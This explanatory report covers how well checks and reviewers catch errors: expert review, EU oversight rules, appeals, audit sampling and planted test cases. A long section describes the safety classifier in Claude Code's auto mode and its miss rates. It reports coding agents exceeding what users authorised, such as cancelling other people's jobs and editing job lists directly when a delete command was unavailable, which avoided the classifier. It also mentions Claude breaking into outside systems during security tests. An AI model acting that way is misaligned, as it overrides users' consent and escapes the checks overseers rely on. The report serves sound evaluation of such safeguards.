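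| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Experts changed their own rating | 21% | 17% |

The experts noticed fewer than half of the planted errors overall, catching 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They seldom changed their ratings, whether or not the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it.

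Keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a planted error. Experts changed about 65 of 312 ratings after seeing planted errors, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the false score and away from the correct one. The planted errors therefore misled the experts in about 11 of these ratings, even though the experts failed to object to more than half of the errors. Rating before they saw the AI's scores may have protected them, but the study had no comparison group that saw the scores from the start.

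But people may also hold on to their own mistakes. In a video about cell division, the AI correctly pointed out that the narrator had put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Overall, the experts' average error against the reference scores still fell from 0.87 points in the first round to 0.73 in the second. Part of that gain may come from practice, and the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. The gain was smaller when the reference was instead a consensus of the experts' first ratings.

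A check also has to be able to change what happens. The officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert had the formal authority to end the matter, but the principal could still start a police response without them. However good a reviewer's judgement, review is not a safeguard if the reviewer can only add a comment or makes a decision after the police have arrived.

These conditions can conflict. Gathering new evidence takes time, and a guard can't spend ten minutes on an independent assessment if the gun may be real. One solution is to require stronger evidence for more serious actions. A flag alone could be enough to lock a door or send a nearby staff member to look, while an armed response or an arrest would need evidence from outside the image.

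### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a person's face in a database without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in some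 of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

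Article 14 is strongest in giving reviewers the power to stop an action. It does not require them to use evidence the system didn't have, or to record a view before they see its output. Two officers who know that the software has reported a match could separately compare the same pair of photographs and be fooled by the same resemblance. An organisation that wants more protection can require one of them to look for other evidence, such as proof of where the person was. The two-person rule also applies only to matches, so it does not cover cases where the software fails to recognise a wanted person.

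### What appeals can correct

People who are wrongly flagged can sometimes have the decision reversed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months to do it. Platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

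An appeal can be a good check because users often have information the classifier lacked. For instance, a parent can explain that a photograph of a child was for a doctor. But users usually appeal after the platform has acted. An appeal can restore an account, but no similar process can undo an arrest at gunpoint.

Appeals also give only a rough count of false alarms. Meta reversed about 1,800 decisions on appeal in 2024, according to European Commission figures. If unchallenged decisions were wrong as often as challenged ones, the total number of wrong decisions would be about 35,000. The real number is probably between the two, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

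Appeals almost never reveal misses, since nobody appeals against a pass that suits them. In the messaging example, a perfect appeals process could correct all 9,990 false alarms and leave all 200 misses in place. Occasionally, a flagged user may protest that the platform left up similar posts by others, which could point to a miss. The Digital Services Act lets people who have reported illegal content complain if the platform decides to leave it up. That can correct a miss, but only after someone has seen the content, recognised it as illegal and reported it.

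## When is a classifier a better checker than a person, and do two checks beat one?

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage. But users get so many harmless requests that they may stop reading them. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, and has tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

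### How auto mode works

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, it treats the agent's actions in three ways:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked.
- Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
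- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to websites.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to allow an action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and this second answer is final.

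In both stages, the model gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the results of earlier commands, in which an attacker could hide instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input.

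Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage does:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. If we treat the first two columns as a single test, the likelihood ratio of a block rises from 11 to about 200, which makes a block much stronger evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio of a pass also rises, from 0.07 to 0.17, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety.

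The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval is also approximate, because 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of cases, so the figures may be averages of several runs. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

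In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent then overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

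### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests in a row tend to stop paying attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests in the March figures and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Like the override rates for drug warnings, these rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of requests for single actions, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

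In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help either, since developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. The survey can't show why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

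*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than asking them about each action or having a model review it.

Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may just be tired. Software that learned from those approvals would start to permit requests that its users had been too tired to read.

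### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

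Anthropic gives enough numbers to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. The testers also got worse over a session, stopping about 17% of the commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, and so could the low-prevalence effect, since a person who has seen 50 harmless requests comes to expect another.

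If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point. The real gain may be smaller, because the testers decided without the classifier's help. A user who knew that the classifier had already allowed a command might look at it even less closely, as the mammogram readers did when the AI had marked nothing.

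The exact figures are open to doubt. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned and reported the study. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer with a live database at risk may read more carefully, but would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

The choice of commands matters more. They were clearly dangerous, so both the testers and the classifier would probably catch fewer in ordinary work. The classifier may also have had an advantage, because it looks for actions that don't match the request, and a swapped-in command probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. Its typical miss in real use is an action that looks like part of the job. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates from the experiment, so the two can be compared only on dangerous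 commands.

Anthropic offers a second comparison, from real use in May and June 2026. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still have more harmful sessions. Suppose two equally large groups of users work in the two modes. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% is 63 harmful ones. If they flag 3,000 auto mode sessions, many of them over something trivial, 2.4% is 72. People also choose their mode, and those who insist on approving each action may be doing riskier work. Finally, if the safety systems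 or the grading model overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the classifier's misses won't show up in the results.

### Why another test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster, where similarly named jobs belong to other people or other tickets. The researchers wrote 128 such requests about cancelling jobs, deleting stored files, deleting old branches (parallel versions of a project's code) and restarting services. They fixed in advance what each request authorised. The agent tried 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

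| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, missed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier examined | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits, which it never examines | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The file edits explain part of the 81%. In these tasks, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list directly, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier didn't misjudge these edits because it never received them, just as the gun detector at Antioch High School may never have received a usable image of the pistol. The user bears the damage either way, so the right figure is 81% for auto mode as a whole and 70% for the classifier.

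The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones. Across all tasks, its decisions gave no information about which actions were authorised, but the results differed between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 authorised ones. The false alarms came mostly from restarts, where the agent often retried a blocked command and each attempt counted separately.

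Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds more to the size of an action than to whether the user authorised it. Auto mode missed 94% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range, though part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. The classifier would need the results of the agent's earlier commands to work out who owns a job, but Anthropic withholds those results to protect the classifier from hidden instructions.

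The study covered only artificial tasks, one AI model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Another AI model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Agents may find the usual commands more often in real projects than they did in the test, in which case fewer unauthorised actions would be file edits.

The researchers don't regard their result as a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%, which they describe as a rate for production traffic. That description is too generous, because the 17% comes from the 52 selected cases. Other tests have given other rates again:

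| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Attacks inserted by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions, March 2026 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier examined | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the projects it protects, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set that Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate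 in real use.

Some of the spread in the table reflects different versions of the classifier, but the type of harmful action matters more. Sending a password to an unknown website is dangerous whoever asked for it, but whether cancelling a job is harmful depends on whose job it is. A miss rate is therefore an average over the mix of cases the testers chose. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of clear-cut dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. It will miss 17% overall if one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, and 41% if half are. To know its own miss rate, a company needs to know which kinds of dangerous action its agents attempt.

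A good result can also have little to do with the classifier. In tests by Trajectory Labs, another outside company, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks themselves, so the test provides very little evidence of how many the classifier would have stopped.

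### When a person is the better checker

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

This advice is compatible with the company's finding that its testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven, because that experiment measured how people handle a long stream of routine requests. A developer who reviews three changes to a live database in a week has more at stake and less to tire them. The developer also knows things the classifier can only infer, such as which branches "clean up my branches" was supposed to cover. That knowledge is especially useful because most of the classifier's known misses are mistakes about consent.

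The case for using a classifier is strongest when there are many actions and the danger is visible in the command itself. A person is easier to justify when there are few actions, each could do great harm, and the answer depends on what the user meant. No experiment has yet tested how well people do in those cases, so the advice to rely on them rests on plausible reasoning. It also works only if people save their attention for those cases. A user who also reviews every file search will probably be tired by the time a risky database command arrives.

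### What a second check adds

If two checks, A and B, both examine a case and either can stop it, a harmful case gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is:

share missed by both = A's miss rate × share of A's misses that B also misses

An operator can multiply the miss rates of two checks, A and B, to get their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent, meaning that B misses the same share of the harmful cases A misses as of those A catches. If each check misses 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, they miss 1% together. With the same individual miss rates, they miss 5% together if B misses half of the cases A misses. If B misses all of them, the combined rate is still 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

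In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. As a result, 110 commands got past both, about ten more than if their errors had been independent. Even with independent errors, the testers would have added little, because they stopped only 13.6% of the commands and so would have caught only about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses.

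Shared errors do more damage when both checks are good, because the operator then expects more from combining them. Even unrelated checks can share errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and each check misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 91% of them. Each check then misses 10% of harmful cases overall. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. But if their errors are independent only within each group, both miss 8.3% of harmful cases, because about 83% of the hard ones get past both.

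Different evidence helps here, as it does with gun alerts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that a checker let through less harm when it could examine what a command had done in an isolated copy of the project than when it had only the text.

### Checking passes and checking flags

In the setups discussed so far, either check could stop a case. Many organisations instead use the second check only to confirm flags, as the Baltimore County school district did with gun alerts. A second check used this way can remove false alarms, but it can't catch cases the first check missed, and it can add misses by clearing correct flags.

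Suppose the messaging service from the first section adds a second check that flags 80% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, with errors independent of the classifier's.

| | Harmful messages caught | Misses | False alarms | Messages the second check examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Second check on flags | 640 | 360 | about 500 | 10,790 |
| Second check on passes | 960 | 40 | about 59,400 | 989,210 |

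Adding a second check on the messages the classifier flags removes 95% of the false alarms but raises the number of missed harmful messages from 200 to 360. If the second check is run on the messages the classifier passes instead, the misses fall to 40, but there are about six times as many false alarms and a vast amount of extra work. If that check tended to miss the same messages as the classifier, and missed 150 of the 200 harmful messages the classifier had passed, it would catch only 50 more, with the same extra work and false alarms.

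Auto mode's second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, so when Anthropic added it, the number of misses could rise but not fall. The rule that brings in the user after repeated blocks has the same limitation. The user can then permit an action the classifier wrongly blocked, but won't hear about the actions it wrongly allowed.

### AI judges that overlook omissions

Organisations often use one AI model to check another's work, but the two models can share a blind spot. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that draft the clinical note from a recording of the consultation. There are too many notes for people to check, so a second model, called a judge, compares each one with the transcript. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

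*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice omissions. The researchers prepared notes that contained the important facts from each transcript, then made flawed copies by removing one fact or by adding or altering a statement. Eight versions of a judge scored each flawed note and its original. With ties counted as half, the flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when a statement was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

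The researchers tried five families of remedy. The table gives an example of each:

| Remedy | Notes with an omission that the judge flagged | Intact notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | rose from 9.6% to 40.3% | rose from 8.9% to 31.8% |
| Ask for a score instead of a yes or no | fell from 40.3% to 4.7% | fell from 31.8% to 5.7% |
| Ask eight times and combine the scores | rose from 4.7% to 8.3% | rose from 5.7% to 6.5% |
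| Add an instruction to report omissions | rose from 13.1% to 25.6% | stayed at 12.1% |
| Let a program rewrite the judge's instructions | fell from 13.0% to 8.4% | stayed at 6.4% |

The first three remedies mostly changed how readily the judge flagged any note, much as moving a threshold would. The added instruction helped, but the judge still flagged more than 10% of intact notes, the highest rate the researchers considered usable. Asking eight times added little because a judge gave the same verdict on the same note in 93% of repeated runs. Eight opinions would have been far more useful than one if the judge's errors had been independent.

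Fox and colleagues attribute the failure to omissions leaving no text for the judge to point to. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaced a search for something missing with a series of checks for something present. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and neither worked well when the note mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere.

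Switching to another company's model helped only partly. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight versions with a Google Gemini model. It was again much better at spotting additions and alterations than omissions, although one version flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and few intact ones. The Gemini model also had more room to reason, which may account for some of the gain. An organisation can't assume that two models' errors are independent just because different companies built them.

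Fox works at Composo, a company that uses one of the tested judges, and the doctor who checked samples of the study's material also co-wrote the study. But the study's claims are cautious, and other researchers have found the same weakness in language models outside medicine. Auto mode's typical miss may be a related problem. The classifier finds a request that resembles consent but fails to detect that the required consent is missing.

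Human reviewers don't seem to have this blind spot for omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors. That was a different task, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But if they carried over to clinical notes, adding a doctor who caught only a quarter of the omissions to an AI judge would help more than adding seven more opinions from the same model.

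## How can misses be counted when passed cases are not checked?

An operator can count its classifier's misses only by finding out whether some of the cases that passed should have been flagged. If reviewers check only flagged cases, the operator's records contain no misses, and recall calculated from them will be perfect however bad the classifier is.

### Why recall looks perfect when people check only flags

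In the messaging example, the service knows of only the 800 harmful messages that reviewers confirmed, all of which the classifier had flagged. The classifier's recall therefore appears to be 800 of 800, or 100%, as it would for any classifier with at least one correct flag.

Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification bias. *Partial verification* means that only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* explains that this test is often slow, costly or invasive, so doctors give it mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre,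 so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It needs definitive results for at least some of the people who tested negative. The share of them who have the disease, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes, then gives the expected number of cases among those whom nobody checked. For a classifier, the correction is:

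estimated misses = number of passes × share of checked passes that are harmful

estimated recall = correct flags / (correct flags + estimated misses)

Suppose moderators check a random 10,000 of the 989,210 messages a classifier passed and find 2 harmful ones. Scaling up to all the passed messages gives an estimate of 989,210 × 2 / 10,000, or about 198 misses. If the classifier flagged 800 harmful messages, its estimated recall is about 80%. Without scaling up, the moderators would count only the 2 misses they found and report a recall of 800 / 802, or 99.8%.

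The difference can be large in real data too. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examined a test for breast cancer in which doctors draw cells from a lump with a thin needle. The correction lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, which raised the estimated miss rate from 3% to 14%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, barely changed.

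The correction assumes that whether someone checks a passed case does not depend on whether it is harmful, except through information that the calculation takes into account. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". A random sample meets this condition by design, but user reports do not. If moderators opened only 500 passed messages that users had reported, and 50 were harmful, the formula would give nearly 99,000 misses and a recall of 0.8%. The service should instead count those 50 misses without scaling them up, and estimate the rest from a random sample of the messages that nobody reported.

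Even with a random sample, the correction is unreliable when the checks turn up few misses, as simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed. A random 10,000 passes in the messaging example would contain 2 misses on average, but the number in any one sample varies:

| Misses found in 10,000 passes | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
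|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99 | 89% |
| 2 | 198 | 80% |
| 4 | 396 | 67% |

The chance of finding none is about 13%, in which case the corrected recall is no better than the uncorrected one.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers study a broader version of the problem, called *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017 and describes verification bias as closely related.

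*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) defines the recorded outcome as Y = D × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and D is 1 if the decision allows the true outcome to be observed and 0 if not. In one of its examples, Y\* is whether a defendant would commit misconduct if a judge released him before trial. If the judge detains him, D is 0 and so is Y, whatever he would have done. On the messaging service, D is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, so every harmful message that passes goes into the records as harmless.

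The court example also shows why a correction can fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the complication that a judge may know things that are not in the file. She may release only one of two defendants with identical files because of how he answered her questions. The defendants she releases are then a poor guide to those she detains, even when their files match. The same problem arises when a moderator opens passed messages on a hunch.

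Researchers can assume that the decisions were random after accounting for the recorded data, and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Or they can drop these assumptions and report a range. For a service that has checked no passed cases, that range is useless because the number of misses could be anything from 0 to 989,210, and recall anything from 0.08% to 100%.

Selective labels can also affect a classifier's training. A model that learns only from observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that it may do so wrongly. When a service retrains its classifier on reviewed flags, the training data includes thousands of false alarms but no misses.

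### Auditing a random sample of passes

A random audit of passes avoids the bias, but a small one usually finds few misses, if any. In the messaging example, about 1 pass in 4,946 is a miss, so a random sample of 3,000 passes contains 0.6 misses on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 200/989,210)^3,000, or about 55%.

A random sample with no misses still rules out very large numbers of misses. If a share p of the passes is harmful, the chance that n random passes contain no miss is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: if n random passes contain no miss, they can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 3/n of all passes. For a sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1% of all passes, or about 989 misses. With 800 correct flags and 989 misses, recall would be 45%, so the classifier could be missing more than half of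 the harmful messages even though the auditors found no misses in their sample.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used the same rule when they tested how easily people can trick AI models into helping with weapons or cyberattacks. On two of the models, none of the 1,500 methods they tried worked reliably. They calculated that finding a reliable method, if one existed, would probably cost an attacker at least $14,200 in each area of harm, but they did not declare the models secure.

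Finding one miss also leaves recall uncertain. One miss in 3,000 passes suggests about 330 misses in total and a recall of 71%, but the 95% interval for recall runs from about 30% to 99%. To narrow it to between 73% and 86%, the auditors would have to find about 25 misses, which means reading an eighth of all passes, or nearly 124,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, that would take about 340 hours.

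The limit becomes a bigger problem as the number of cases grows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake that disabled both the filters and the records of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the chats for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people had deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

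If staff also read a random 3,000 of the 133 million unflagged chats and found them all harmless, there could still be up to about 133,000 harmful chats among the 133 million, by the rule of three.

An audit also can't find misses in cases that never entered the pool it samples. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems, and disclosed three on 30 July 2026. The search, which relied on AI agents, had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They found a fourth incident in the omitted transcripts, so a random audit of the original 141,000 could not have revealed it.

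### Looking where misses are likely

Auditors can find more misses with the same number of checks if they sample more heavily from the passes with the highest scores, because many harmful cases that pass will have scored just under the threshold. Suppose half of the 200 misses are among the 1% of passes with the highest scores. Those 9,892 messages contain 100 misses, so checking 1,000 of them would find about ten. The auditors would use their other 2,000 checks on a random sample of the remaining passes, where they would probably find none.

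The auditors need to estimate the misses in each group, or stratum, separately and then add the estimates. Pooling the results would overstate the total because they deliberately checked a larger share of the suspicious messages. Ten misses in 3,000 checks would suggest about 3,300 misses in total, more than 16 times the true number.

| Passes | Number | Checked | Misses found | Passes that each check represents | Estimated misses |
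|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 9,892 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 99 |
| All others | 979,318 | 2,000 | 0 | 490 | 0 |

The estimate is 99 misses and 89% recall. That recall is too high because the estimate includes none of the 100 misses with low scores. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 1,469 misses in the lower stratum. The auditors had an 18% chance of finding at least one miss there. Finding one would have added 490 to the estimate and cut estimated recall to 58%.

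Sampling by score is therefore an excellent way to collect examples of misses, but in this case it makes the estimated count only slightly more accurate. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 257 misses for a simple random sample of 3,000 and about 223 for this one. It would fall to about 82 if the top 1% held 190 of the 200 misses, but the operator doesn't know in advance whether the misses are that concentrated.

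Auditors also need to sample the low-scoring passes, even though the sample will usually contain no misses, because the classifier may score a threat in unfamiliar slang near zero. If they read only high-scoring passes, they would get the same result whether the other 979,318 messages contained ten misses or ten thousand.

Operators can also form strata from other information. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes' correction to three screening tests at once, in a study of prostate cancer. A messaging service could group the messages it passed by score, sender history and whether anyone had complained, as long as it took a random sample from every group and weighted the results.

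### Sampling what people view

YouTube estimates its *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, by having reviewers judge a random sample of watched videos. In 2021 the company put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 views would contain about five violations. Misses in the messaging example are about one-eighth as common, so they are much harder to count.

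The rate measures exposure rather than the number of misses. A video that a million people watch before YouTube removes it adds far more to the rate than one that ten people watch. This makes sense for harms such as misinformation, which depend largely on the size of the audience. It would be a poor measure for images of child abuse that a small group trades in private.

The violative view rate can also fall without any improvement in detection. If people uploaded half as many violating videos and the classifier caught the same share of them (its recall), the rate would fall by about half. To calculate recall, YouTube would need an estimate of the violating videos still on the site and a count of those it had caught.

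### Planting harmful cases

Operators can plant harmful cases and count how many get through, instead of searching for rare misses. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using *threat image projection* software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards whether she caught it. To test a classifier, the operator has to insert the case before the classifier examines it.

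The operator knows that every planted case is harmful, so a small test gives a precise estimate of recall. If a classifier catches 160 of 200 planted messages, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. A random audit would require more than 120,000 checks to produce an interval that narrow.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for planted cases being easier or harder to catch than real ones. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of threats in familiar wording and 40% of those in new slang, and a fifth of real threats use new slang. Its true recall is 80%. If all the planted messages use familiar wording, the test will estimate recall at about 90%, and planting more of them will make the operator more confident in that wrong figure.

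Operators can easily make this mistake, because their harmful examples usually come from cases someone has already caught. A service that planted copies of messages its classifier had previously flagged would measure a recall close to 100%. People who write new examples may do better, but they have to guess what offenders will try next. A planted image can also be recognizable as planted, for instance if its edges or lighting don't match the rest of the picture.

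Planted cases are also useful inside an audit, because auditors overlook rare cases just as other reviewers do. Suppose an operator mixes 50 known harmful messages into the 3,000 passes and the auditors catch 35 of them. The auditors have probably overlooked about 30% of the real misses too, so the operator should estimate the total by dividing the number of real misses they found by 0.7. This correction works only if the real misses are about as easy to recognise as the planted messages.

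### Waiting for later outcomes

In medicine, some misses become apparent later. MASAI, a Swedish trial that published its final results in 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read most of them, while two read those with the highest scores. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

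| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Women in the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, against 1.76 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it didn't show that AI reduces the rate. These were also misses by the whole screening process, including the radiologists, so they don't give the miss rate of the software alone.

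The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so the women screened without AI probably had several dozen that neither the radiologists nor two years of follow-up revealed. If that group also had 420 cancers, the total in the AI group, the sensitivity of ordinary screening would be about 62%, not 73.8%.

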